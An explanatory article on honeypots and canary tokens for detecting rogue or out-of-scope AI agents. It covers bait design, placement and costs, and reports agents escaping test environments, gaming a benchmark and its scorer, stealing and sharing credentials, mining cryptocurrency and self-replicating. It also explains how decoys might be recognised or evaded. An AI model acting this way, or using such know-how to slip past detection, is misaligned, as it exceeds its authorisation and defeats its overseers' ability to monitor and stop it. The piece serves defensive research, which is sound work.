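# Honeypots for detecting rogue AI agents outside monitored channels

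## What a honeypot is and which AI agents it is meant to catch

A honeypot is a decoy computer system or service that looks useful but does no real work. Its owner watches who connects to it. It might be a server with a login prompt or a database that appears to be open to the internet. Legitimate users have no reason to connect, so any recorded contact, called a hit, is suspicious. Defenders have used honeypots against human intruders and automated malware for about forty years. Since late 2024, researchers have also built them for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal on their own.

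Honeypots are appealing because the defender needs to know little in advance. Most other detection methods compare activity with a pattern. Signature-based tools look for traces of known attacks, such as a malicious file seen before, while behavioural tools learn what is usual on a network and flag departures from it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect AI agents to weaken both. An agent can write new code for each target, and it can use the same administrative tools as the agents that companies deploy on purpose. PROMPTFLUX, a malware family that Google documented in 2025, already uses a language model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. A decoy requires neither a known attack signature nor a model of usual behaviour. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog essay by a network security engineer, applies the same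 reasoning to agents on a programmer's own machine. It argues that legitimate agents do so many different things that proper conduct is harder to define than a specific violation, such as touching a credential that no task ever mentioned.

The strength of the evidence from a hit still depends on where the decoy is placed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false alarms from decoys deep inside a private network. On a workstation that several programmers share, one of them may find a planted password and use it in good faith, as the blog essay acknowledges. On the open internet, scanners and botnets (networks of hijacked devices) try every address they can find, so a hit there is good evidence of unauthorised contact but very weak evidence of an AI agent.

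### From Stoll's files to canary tokens

The classic case began in August 1986, when an intruder broke into computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Stoll and his colleagues let the man continue while they printed out his keystrokes and tried to trace him. His connections were too short for telephone technicians to trace him beyond a particular German city. To keep him connected longer, the laboratory's staff wrote fake memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and put them on an obscure machine with alarms attached. The printouts had shown him searching system after system for words such as "nuclear", "sdi" and "norad". He found the memos and read them for more than an hour, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace.

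The memos also offered more documents by post from a fictitious secretary. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to her. The letter pointed to a second person whom the network traces had not revealed.

Stoll's watched machine and his planted detail, which reveals when someone has used it, led to separate kinds of tools. Those based on the watched machine include Honeyd, which imitates network services, and Cowrie, which imitates a server that accepts remote logins over SSH, the usual protocol for controlling a machine by typed commands. Specialists sort these systems by interaction level, meaning how much a visitor can do inside. A fake login prompt is low-interaction, while a working operating system that the visitor can explore freely is high-interaction. The boundary is loose. *Honeypots for AI Agents* counts Cowrie as high-interaction, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues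 reserve the term for real or nearly real systems, and by that definition a fake login service has a lower interaction level.

The planted detail developed into the honeytoken, or canary token, which is a credential, file or record that has no legitimate use and triggers an alarm when someone uses it. For example, the Canarytokens service can generate a fake key to an Amazon cloud account or a Word document that sends an alert when someone opens it.

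Decoys aimed at language models came much later. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, dates them to late 2024, when two groups independently added prompt injections to honeypots. A prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, with the aim of getting the model to follow it as an instruction. Reworr and Volkov used prompt injections to make an attacking agent reveal itself, and Pasquini and colleagues used them to make an agent sabotage its own attack.

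### Three kinds of agent

An agent has a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's tools, limits its commands and returns their results to it. Normally it also has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can stop it. The agents a honeypot might catch differ in their relation to their operator.

An attack agent breaks into systems because its operator told it to. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against around thirty organisations. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that it was Chinese and state-sponsored. The agent did 80 to 90% of the work, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. People still chose the targets and could have called the operation off.

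An out-of-scope agent has a legitimate operator but acts beyond what that operator authorised. *Rogue Chinese bots*, an October 2026 column in Mint, describes a fleet of agents on a cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. Their task was to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. To do this, they tried to get around the anti-bot protections of Amap, a map service, and probed protected systems along the way. After an informal group of researchers made the activity public, Tencent confirmed that it came from evaluations of other companies' models. The researchers found no sign that the agents had got into private systems.

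A rogue agent acquires or keeps resources with no operator in control of it. For example, a model might copy its own weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company that built it, install them on stolen machines and keep running there. This example is hypothetical. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classifies recent incidents and concludes that agents have already broken out of their test environments and into outside systems, but have not yet fully escaped.

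News reports use "rogue" far more broadly. One of the researchers behind the Tencent findings applies it to any agent that acts outside the bounds of its task, and journalists have applied it to the OpenAI agents that attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. A scholar of technology law objects, in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, that the word makes such agents sound beyond their makers' control, when the companies could have set limits but did not. The objection is fair for those incidents, since OpenAI could stop its agents. It is also a reason to keep the narrow sense, because nobody could simply stop an agent that was rogue in that sense, and whoever found one would have no company to contact.

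A decoy records the time, the network address, the commands a visitor ran and the credential it tried. An attack agent, an out-of-scope agent and a rogue agent looking for the same cloud password could leave identical entries. They differ in what a person asked for and whether that person can still switch the agent off, and the decoy records neither. Even the network address may belong to a victim whose machine the agent took over earlier. *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes it as an advantage that the alarm goes off whether an agent had overly broad permissions, followed a malicious instruction hidden in a document, or ran on a model that someone had tampered with. But not knowing the cause is a serious handicap for anyone looking specifically for rogue agents, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues call telling highly autonomous agents under human control from those outside it an unsolved problem.

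### What developers and providers cannot see

Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the whole operation ran through Anthropic's own service. That service was a monitored channel, meaning a route on which someone can see and stop what an agent does. Other monitored channels include a company's internal platform for its agents and the API through which outside software sends requests to a hosted model. A provider that watches such a channel can learn far more from it than from any honeypot, because it can read everything the agent asks of the model. The reason to use honeypots is to detect agents that operate outside these channels.

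The plainest way to run an agent outside monitored channels is to use an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without going through a provider. Open-weight models used to be much weaker than commercial ones, which limited the worry, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that in April 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored higher than Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis. The hardware can also be modest. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues report building an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It runs an open-weight model on the computers it has compromised and works out a separate attack for each new target. A model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) was enough to keep the worm spreading through an isolated test network.

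An operator can also divide the work among providers so that each sees only a harmless-looking fragment. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which one model alone produced working malicious code 3% of the time, while Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded 43% of the time. Attackers have also done this in practice, combining Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a campaign against the Mexican government.

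A rogue agent could also use models that somebody else pays for. If it has a stolen API key, the string of characters that identifies a paying customer, its requests reach the provider under the name of a customer with an ordinary history. A hijacked endpoint is worse for defenders. The agent sends its requests to a model server that a company or hobbyist runs privately and has left exposed, so only the owner is in a position to notice, and the owner may see nothing except a busier machine. Both gaps follow from how access to models works, but how much a rogue agent would use them is a guess.

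### What a self-sustaining agent would need

In November 2024 METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, published the rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once listed it among the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version drops it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

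An agent that nobody supports first needs compute, and large models run on expensive processors. It can rent these, which takes money, or break into them, which usually takes credentials. It also needs somewhere to keep its harness and its weights, preferably in several copies, so that losing one machine does not shut it down. An agent only has to store its own weights if they are secret, because public weights can be downloaded again. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested skipped the transfer of weights and downloaded the same model from Hugging Face's public library, although no one had suggested it.

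Early tests found these skills uneven. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), split replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out, installing them on new compute and staying there. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models were consistently good at obtaining compute but poor at copying themselves onto it and keeping their access.

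By May 2026 the later steps had become feasible, at least against easy targets. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to break into a vulnerable web server, take its login credentials and install a working copy of a model on it. In runs where the model didn't refuse, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models were copying an open-weight model, since they have no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one processor, copied itself in 33% of runs. In a further trial it passed through three servers on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. The researchers had given each server one simple flaw, no defences and a suitable processor, and they ended the trial themselves. Because they had told the agent to replicate, the experiment measured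 ability and provides little evidence about whether an agent would try this unasked.

The newest assessment, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), examines whether a model could survive on cheap household devices and suggests that small models may be months away from doing so. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The larger GLM-5.2 spread an installation across all eight machines of a simplified network in four of five trials. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that these machines were emulated Android devices with a control port deliberately left open, and that GLM-5.2, which takes up more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model than itself.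 No model small enough to fit on the devices can yet do the whole job reliably. Speed is also an obstacle, since fifteen television boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, so slow that setting up one new host would take days.

The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that Anthropic's projection that small models will reach the required ability by the end of 2026 extends a past trend, and that its experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told the same outlet that the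 likelihood of models spreading by themselves is unknown but above zero. That seems about right, since the separate abilities exist in laboratories, under generous conditions, but no one has shown an agent that combines them and keeps itself running on the real internet.

For a defender, though, the form such an agent took would matter as much as the date. A slow replicator on household devices would have to try a great many of them, and each attempt could hit a decoy. Copies of the worm that Guan and colleagues built similarly return to difficult targets until an attack works. An agent that broke into a few data centres would make far fewer attempts, so decoys would have to be placed close to the processors it was targeting. Zhou and Freeman, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, also imagine a model that "scams people for compute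 credits". Such a model might never touch a decoy server.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose placing decoys where a self-sustaining agent would have to go for resources. They think these decoys could be one of the few early warnings available, but they admit the idea is speculative. At least one agent has already gone outside its assigned scope to obtain such a resource. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 report in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Stoll caught a human intruder with memos on a subject the man was already searching for, and the question is whether a defender can similarly use a rogue agent's need for resources to find it.

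## Choosing the bait and where to put it

No one has yet observed what a rogue agent looks for, so defenders have to infer what it would need from its situation. It would have no budget, no legal identity and no operator to renew its server. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore conclude that decoys belong around GPU clusters, stores of cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. They also suggest imitating model weights and banks that check their customers' identity.

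The bait must be something that a rogue agent needs badly enough to go after and that few other visitors have a reason to touch. These requirements conflict because computing power and money are also useful to almost anyone else who breaks into computers.

### Attract, deceive, gather, integrate

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, whose report is the fullest design proposal so far, divide the work into four steps. A decoy has to be where agents look. On the open internet, it should appear in search engines or in the results of scanners that list exposed services. On a private network, it should sit where an intruder would plausibly pass and where employees have no reason to go. What the decoy imitates affects which visitors it attracts. A remote-login server draws whatever is scanning at the time, an unknown share of which are AI agents. An imitation industrial control system or military network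 should draw a larger share of capable agents.

To deceive the agent, the decoy has to behave like the real thing from the first probe. This limits how tempting the bait can be. A server with a default password and well-known vulnerabilities attracts attention, but a careful attacker knows that people rarely leave a valuable machine so poorly secured.

How much information a decoy should gather depends on its purpose. A decoy used only as an alarm has to report quickly and can then shut the visitor out. A research decoy has to let the visit continue, which takes more resources and gives the visitor more chances to misuse the machine. Anyone looking for rogue agents will usually want the longer visit, because a rogue agent and a thief's tool may differ only in what they do with a resource once they have it.

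Integration means connecting the decoy to people or systems that can act on its alerts. An alert can go to a security team, or it can automatically block a network address or cut the permissions of a company's own agent. Organisations can also pool their records, because one decoy captures only a small part of the activity. They should use what they learn to design the next decoy.

### Computing power, credentials and money

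Of the possible baits, a GPU cluster is the one a rogue agent most clearly needs. An agent that runs on a large model stops when its processors stop, and few machines can run such a model. Agents that run on smaller models need a cluster less. The experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built needed only one graphics processor, so it could run on far more machines.

GPU servers do worse on the second test because they also attract criminals, who already break into servers to mine cryptocurrency or resell the capacity. What a visitor installs is only weak evidence of who it is. A mining operation has no use for a language model, but a human thief might run one on stolen processors, and the Alibaba-linked agent that left its test environment mined cryptocurrency. Neither mining nor running a model therefore shows whether the visitor is a human or an AI agent. GPUs are also hard to fake,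 because a visitor that starts a model expects answers at the speed of the advertised hardware. The honeypot's owner must either supply real processors or risk discovery.

Cloud credentials appeal to the same need and cost less to set up, because a honeytoken raises the alarm on first use and needs no working machine behind it. One key can give access to processors, storage and a network address, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that an attacker can't test such a credential without using it. But almost every intruder wants cloud keys, and automated tools collect the ones that programmers publish by mistake. A fake key in public code will therefore trigger alarms for all of them, while far fewer intruders can find one stored on a machine inside a private GPU cluster.

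An open model endpoint is a server that answers anyone's requests to a language model. It suits an agent that cannot get its own processors, and the security company Symantec has run such a decoy. It would also attract people who want free answers and researchers who count exposed servers. An agent that relies on someone else's model has to send it the agent's instructions, recent history and command results. The decoy's owner could therefore read roughly what a commercial provider can read on a monitored channel, which is probably more than any other bait here would reveal. But the decoy has to return good answers to keep the agent using it, so its owner may end up helping a harmful agent work out what to do.

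A cryptocurrency wallet holds money that an agent could use without a bank, for example to rent a server. Thieves also want that money, and a theft reveals little about who or what took it beyond the address where the money goes. On public ledgers such as Bitcoin's, anyone can look up a balance without touching the wallet, so an agent could spot an empty decoy without triggering an alarm. Putting money in the decoy avoids this problem, but the owner can lose the money.

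A rogue agent would repeatedly run into identity checks, and bait can either include them or leave them out. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest a decoy bank that keeps the checks, so that an agent has to forge documents or recruit a person to get through. A decoy data centre could instead rent processors to anyone who pays, without checking identity. It should draw more agents, but it would also draw fraudsters and lawful customers who don't want to send a passport scan to a hosting company, so a hit would not be suspicious in itself. A forged application to the bank is at least evidence of fraud, although human fraudsters also send many of these.

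### A threat gauge made of offers

An earlier, informal proposal starts from the second test to try to avoid this conflict. Its decoys would offer products and services that a young rogue agent would value highly but that businesses and private people would find nearly useless. These decoys would be arranged in layers. Crude ones, such as a suspiciously convenient data centre with no identity checks, would catch unsophisticated agents. Subtler ones in obscure parts of the dark web would advertise fictional services that only an agent with advanced abilities and plans would seek out, such as quantum computing time or molecular manufacturing to order.

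A single dashboard would add up the contacts and serve as a threat gauge. Hits on the crude layer alone would suggest that rogue agents were still at an early stage, while skilled probing of the subtle layer would suggest that more dangerous ones were active. The proposal recommends setting up the decoys now, while such agents are few or absent, to establish the normal level of contact. If contacts then rose sharply from a low level a week after a company released a new open-weight model, the timing would suggest that the model was responsible.

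The baseline is the most useful part of this plan. It lets a defender tolerate miners, scanners and curious people, because the signal is a change in the number or behaviour of visitors. It still doesn't separate rogue agents from attack agents. A strong open-weight model would also give human criminals a better tool, and they might reach the same decoys in the same week as rogue agents.

The layers are harder to defend. The data centre without identity checks fails the proposal's own test, because criminals have an obvious use for one. If an offer of made-to-order molecular manufacturing attracted anyone, it would be journalists and hobbyists. A lack of responses to the subtle layer could mean that no capable agent exists, or that capable agents find the offer absurd. The proposal acknowledges that the most dangerous agents might recognise the traps or never need what they offer. Published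 descriptions of the traps may also end up in the training data of later models.

### Four places for a decoy

Since the same bait draws different visitors in different places, placement can do much of the filtering that the bait cannot.

The open internet is the easiest place to start. Anyone can put a decoy there, and an agent with no access inside any network has to begin with machines it can reach from outside. The drawback is the noise from scanners and botnets.

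Cloud providers are well placed to run honeypots because an agent that tries to rent or steal serious computing power will often deal with them. A provider can build an exact imitation of its own service because it owns the original. It can also compare a hit on the honeypot with payments, new accounts and the use of stolen keys elsewhere on its platform, which an outside researcher doesn't see. But an agent running on television boxes and home routers might never use a cloud provider.

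Decoys inside a company's network produce few false alarms, so a hit usually means that an intruder has already broken in or that an internal agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. This is the most practical use of a decoy for an ordinary company. Finding a rogue agent this way depends on luck, because the agent must first choose that company, which is more likely if the company owns many GPUs.

The weights of an AI laboratory's unreleased models are a bait that outsiders can hardly match. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest decoy files that look like model weights and raise an alert when anybody reads, edits or moves them. A model trying to copy itself out of the company might touch such a file while its operator could still stop it. Spies and thieves would also want the files, so the alerts could help detect them too. This placement doesn't help with open-weight models.

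A laboratory's decoys could therefore catch a model as it escapes, while decoys in the other three places could catch an agent that has already escaped and is looking for computers to run on. A defender who cares about rogue agents in particular has reason to favour laboratories and cloud providers, where the bait is closest to what such an agent would need and the owner can learn most from a hit.

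### Who can host decoys, and at what cost

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already hosts honeypots at scale. Its MadPot network has tens of thousands of sensors that imitate hundreds of different services. When an attacker delivers malware to a sensor, AWS runs it in an isolated environment and watches what it does. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, who draw on Amazon's own accounts, the system can turn a new finding into protective rules for AWS customers within 30 minutes. Amazon also shares findings with governments, internet providers and domain registrars. MadPot helped uncover the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign, and in the first three months of 2023 AWS used its data to stop 1.3 million attempts by botnets to flood a target with traffic.

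Those results concern human attackers and conventional malware. Mittelsteadt and colleagues classify MadPot as a traditional honeypot, and they urge operators of existing networks to add tests for AI agents, even basic ones. This seems the cheapest way to get wide coverage, because these networks already have sensors, analysts and links to people who can act.

Their cost estimates show how far apart the options lie:

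| Decoy | What the owner gets | Set-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Planted credentials and files | about $50 | about $1,200 |
| Thinkst Canary | Ready-made decoy servers and devices for a private network | about $600 | $4,000–5,000 |
| T-Pot | A bundle of simple decoy services facing the internet | $300–2,200 | $13,000–14,000 |
| Palisade Research's agent honeypot | A decoy login server with tests for AI agents | about $8,000 | about $2,000 |
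| Self-built high-interaction server | A full Linux system that intruders can explore | $67,000–115,000 | $61,000–120,000 |
| MadPot | Tens of thousands of sensors | $5–15 million a year | $11–30 million |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Mittelsteadt and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at them, and they list MadPot's one-time set-up cost as an annual cost. The table has no price for a decoy with working GPUs, which would presumably cost more than an ordinary server of the same kind.

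A host needs staff and access to suitable networks as well as money. Operators of power grids and water plants control the networks where decoy industrial systems would have to sit, but often lack the staff to build them. Banks have the staff and the budgets, and they already run the identity checks that an agent might try to pass. Intelligence agencies could pay for honeypot networks that no single organisation can sustain. Security researchers and AI safety researchers can invent new designs but would usually need a partner to run them widely.

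Companies that sell decoys to network defenders may reach customers fastest, since they could add agent detection to existing products. The market for deception technology is worth about $2.7 billion in 2026. But most potential buyers do not yet see attacks by AI agents as a near-term threat, so sellers have little reason to invest. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to act as early customers. The case for public money is even stronger for rogue agents, because a company gains little from detecting an agent that mainly uses someone else's machines.

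### What the agents took on the way to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left an unusually detailed record of agents choosing outside resources for themselves. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but on July 8 they got out through an internal service that supplied their software packages. They were out-of-scope agents rather than rogue ones, because OpenAI operated them throughout and shut the evaluation down on July 20.

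OpenAI was already supplying computing power to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so decoy GPUs might have held little appeal as an end in themselves. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to its reconstruction quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI likewise found that they were looking for answers to copy. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

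*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt's (2026) summary under the same title reports that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Fake scoring code would be more useful to agents trying to fool the scorer than a file of fake solutions, which would attract agents looking for answers to steal.

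The resources the agents used along the way were more ordinary. On July 9 they took over an application on the cloud computing service Modal that anyone could reach without logging in, and used it as a relay and a launchpad. That evening they found a login in a public archive of pasted text. It was for an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and they kept files and stolen credentials in that account until July 13. On July 10 one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials for the other agents.

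OpenAI's agents had done similar things before. On May 26, in an unrelated run, they found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used one to set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. They collected accounts, storage and places to run code even though they had free computing power. This is modest evidence that credentials and hosting make good general-purpose bait, because agents collect them for quite different purposes. However, the evidence comes from one company's models and is little help in predicting what an agent without an operator would do.

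Neither company reports that a decoy helped discover the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to search security records for unusual patterns. The disclosure mentions "decoy activity", which appears to mean actions the intruder took as a distraction. When Hugging Face published it on July 16, the company did not know whose agents were responsible. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack.

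According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained internal secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on July 11. They had first run commands in the open Modal application about 44 hours before that breach, found the pasted login about 34 hours before it, and found the 14 credentials about 19 hours before it. This suggests that a decoy application or a planted credential in any of those places could have produced a hit before the breach. The agent checked what all 14 accounts could do, so it would probably have tried a planted fifteenth too.

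Such a hit would have been easy to ignore, because automated collectors also try credentials that turn up in public. A decoy application's owner would have learned more. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, and a decoy sandbox could have recorded any actions the agents took there as they happened. The most specific bait would have been a private file on Hugging Face labelled as ExploitGym's solutions. Hardly anyone would want it except to cheat, and the agents did download private files belonging to CyberGym, a related test. But they reached private files only after breaking into the production systems, so this alarm would have come late. It might still have been useful, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrative control over several groups of machines.

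The earliest chance for a decoy to detect OpenAI's agents came on June 27, two weeks before the breach, when they scanned the company's research network for open ports. A decoy machine there would probably have registered the contact, but it would only have repeated a warning that staff already had from OpenAI's monitoring tool. Staff traced the scan to the evaluation, saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has since said it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, along with tools that let staff halt an evaluation quickly.

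## Planting credentials and files that raise an alarm

Many newer honeytokens are modeled on the decoy cloud key. Programs that control an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account identify themselves with two text strings, an access key ID and a secret key. Anyone who has both can send the account any command its permissions allow. A defender leaves such a pair in a file and waits for someone to try it.

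### From a planted key to an alert

The key has to belong to a real AWS account, because AWS would reject an invented one without the defender ever learning of the attempt. Thinkst's free Canarytokens service supplies real keys from the company's own AWS account. According to Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022), these keys have no permissions, so a thief who tries one can't read data or run up a bill.

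Next, the defender puts the key where only an intruder or a straying agent would look. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser suggests a file that looks like an old backup, or an extra profile inside the real credentials file. AWS refuses any command sent with the key and records the attempt in CloudTrail, its log of commands. The record includes the network address, the command and some details of the software that sent it. A program that watches the log then alerts the defender.

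The address in the log belongs to the machine where the thief used the key, which may be far from the machine that leaked it. The security company Rapid7 (2016) therefore advised creating a separate key pair for every location. If a key exists only in a file on the build server, any use of it means someone has read that file. The defender has to remember where each key went, and Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) recommends attaching a unique reminder to each one.

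Planted keys have exposed real intruders. In *Canary tokens*, the software company Grafana Labs reports that an attacker checked whether one of its planted AWS keys worked, and that its staff contained the intrusion within minutes. In *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, Tracebit, which sells decoys, credits planted keys with revealing the breach of CircleCI, whose service builds and tests other companies' software.

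### Testing a key without setting it off

An intruder who suspects that a key is a decoy can't test it without sending a command to AWS. Thieves often start by asking AWS whose key they hold. The blog post *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy keys for which AWS answered this question and refused every other request. The answer can make a decoy look genuine. It also names the account, which might reveal the decoy, but by then the attempt is already in the log.

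To test a key without being detected, a thief would need a command that reveals the key's account and leaves no log entry. A few such commands once existed, but by 2022 Thinkst knew of none, although some unlogged commands could still show that a key was valid. Thinkst covers this gap with a second record, an AWS report on when each key was last active. AWS produces the report at most once every four hours, so alerts based on it are late. The report shows which service the thief contacted, but not the command or the network address. Thinkst still considers an alert that comes only from this report especially significant, because the thief may have been trying to avoid detection.

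A thief can still guess that a token is a decoy without testing it. If the thief then leaves it alone, the defender gets no alert. Zeltser warns that researchers have catalogued recognisable features of the tokens that Thinkst hosts, and he recommends that defenders with much at stake host their own.

### Shortening the delay

Because Amazon's logging takes time, an alert arrives 2 to 30 minutes after a key is used, according to Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*. That delay is acceptable against an intruder who stays for weeks, but AI agents work faster. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarises 951 runs in which Tracebit had ten AI models attack a test cloud account. In 95.9% of runs, decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded, at a median of 8 minutes before the first critical action. A logging delay of close to 30 minutes would use up a lead of that size.

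Snare, an open-source tool, sends an alert without relying on the provider's log. AWS's software lets a profile in the configuration file name a command that fetches the credentials. Snare inserts a command that first contacts an alert server and then returns a fake key. In the example in Snare's *Credential-use tripwires for AI agents*, the alert goes out a hundredth of a second after an agent tries to use the profile, before any request reaches AWS.

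This faster approach has two weaknesses. The command is in the file as plain text, so an agent that reads the file before using the profile can see that the command contacts an outside server. A thief could also copy the fake key and send it straight to AWS, which would reject it without alerting anyone. A defender could address the second weakness by having the command return a real decoy key.

### Reading a token and using it

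Reading a file that contains a Canarytokens key or Snare's hook doesn't raise an alarm, so an agent that reads a key and ignores it goes unnoticed. Snare's makers chose this design to catch agents only when they act on what they have found.

Reading from cloud storage, by contrast, requires a command that the provider can log. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a tool that places decoy storage buckets, database tables and stored secrets in a customer's own account. Any logged interaction with these decoys raises an alert, so the defender can detect a visitor who reads a secret but never uses it.

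An operator can also watch for an agent that repeats a token. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, put decoy credentials into the text that a model works from and scan its output for them. This is meant to catch an agent that follows a malicious instruction to reveal its secrets. Suppose the model can see *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and leaks one at random. The chance of an alarm is then

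k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the share of leaked decoys that the scanner misses. With two real credentials, eight decoys and a miss rate of 10%, the chance is 72%. It drops sharply if anything in the text shows which credential really works. Only someone who can read the agent's output can use this method, so it suits monitored channels and can't find a rogue agent.

The fraction k / (m + k) also applies to an intruder who picks one key at random from a file. An agent that tries every key it finds, as one of OpenAI's agents did with 14 Hugging Face credentials, will trigger an alarm even if only one of those keys is a decoy.

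### Model keys, tool servers and weight files

A rogue agent without its own processors might steal a key to a commercial model. Fake OpenAI and Anthropic keys are harder to monitor than fake AWS keys because attempts to use them appear in the model provider's records, which the defender can't see. Snare therefore pairs each fake key with a setting that redirects requests to Snare's server. The alarm goes off only if the visitor's software loads the file and follows that setting. If someone copies only the key and sends it to the real provider, the provider rejects it and the defender gets no alert. Model providers could close this gap by issuing real keys with no permissions and reporting any attempt to use them.

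Other decoys imitate an agent's tools. Agents often reach outside tools, such as a database search, through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Configuration files in the user's folders list these servers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a catalogue of attack techniques that already includes finding these files.

In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, Zeltser adds an entry called "vault" to the list. It leads to a small web program that offers two fake tools, one for reading production secrets and one for querying the production database. Reading the list raises no alarm, but the program sends an alert when a visitor connects, asks which tools exist or calls one. The alert for a call is the most informative because it includes the visitor's request, such as the secret it asked for. The secrets tool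 can also return a decoy AWS key, which raises another alarm if the visitor uses it.

The owner's agent reads the same list. *MCP-DPT* (2026) notes that programs using MCP often start every registered server automatically, so the decoy would raise a false alarm at every session. Zeltser's remedy is to mark the decoy as disabled in the agent's settings. The owner's agent will then touch the decoy only if it finds the entry and connects by some other route. This makes the decoy better at catching outsiders than at catching the owner's agent when it misbehaves.

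A decoy weight file can raise an alarm when somebody loads it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to do this with Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it. The defender inserts a line of code that looks up a unique internet hostname. The model still works normally, but the lookup triggers an alert.

Copying the file does not run the code, so a thief could take it and load it much later, or on a machine with no internet connection, where the lookup would fail. The method also needs a format that can run code, such as Pickle. NVIDIA prefers safer formats such as safetensors, so a Pickle file might look out of place among a laboratory's newest weights. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want an alarm that goes off when anyone reads or moves the file, and that has to come from the storage system. A laboratory could use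 both, because a logged read would show that a model was trying to take the weights, and a later hostname lookup would show that someone had loaded them.

### Whether agents take the bait

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested where a decoy key has to be placed for an agent to use it. The target was a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a real key. In two sessions, a model with 9.7 billion parameters took the real key from that page and exported the records without touching the decoys placed elsewhere.

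Ghifiardi then tested a decoy in place of the leaked key, running 60 sessions with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the real leak, but failed in all 20 with the page removed and all 20 with the decoy. The decoy prevented no more thefts than closing the leak, but it let the system detect the agent and cut it off in 19 of the 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the model read the decoy key and then sent a different string.

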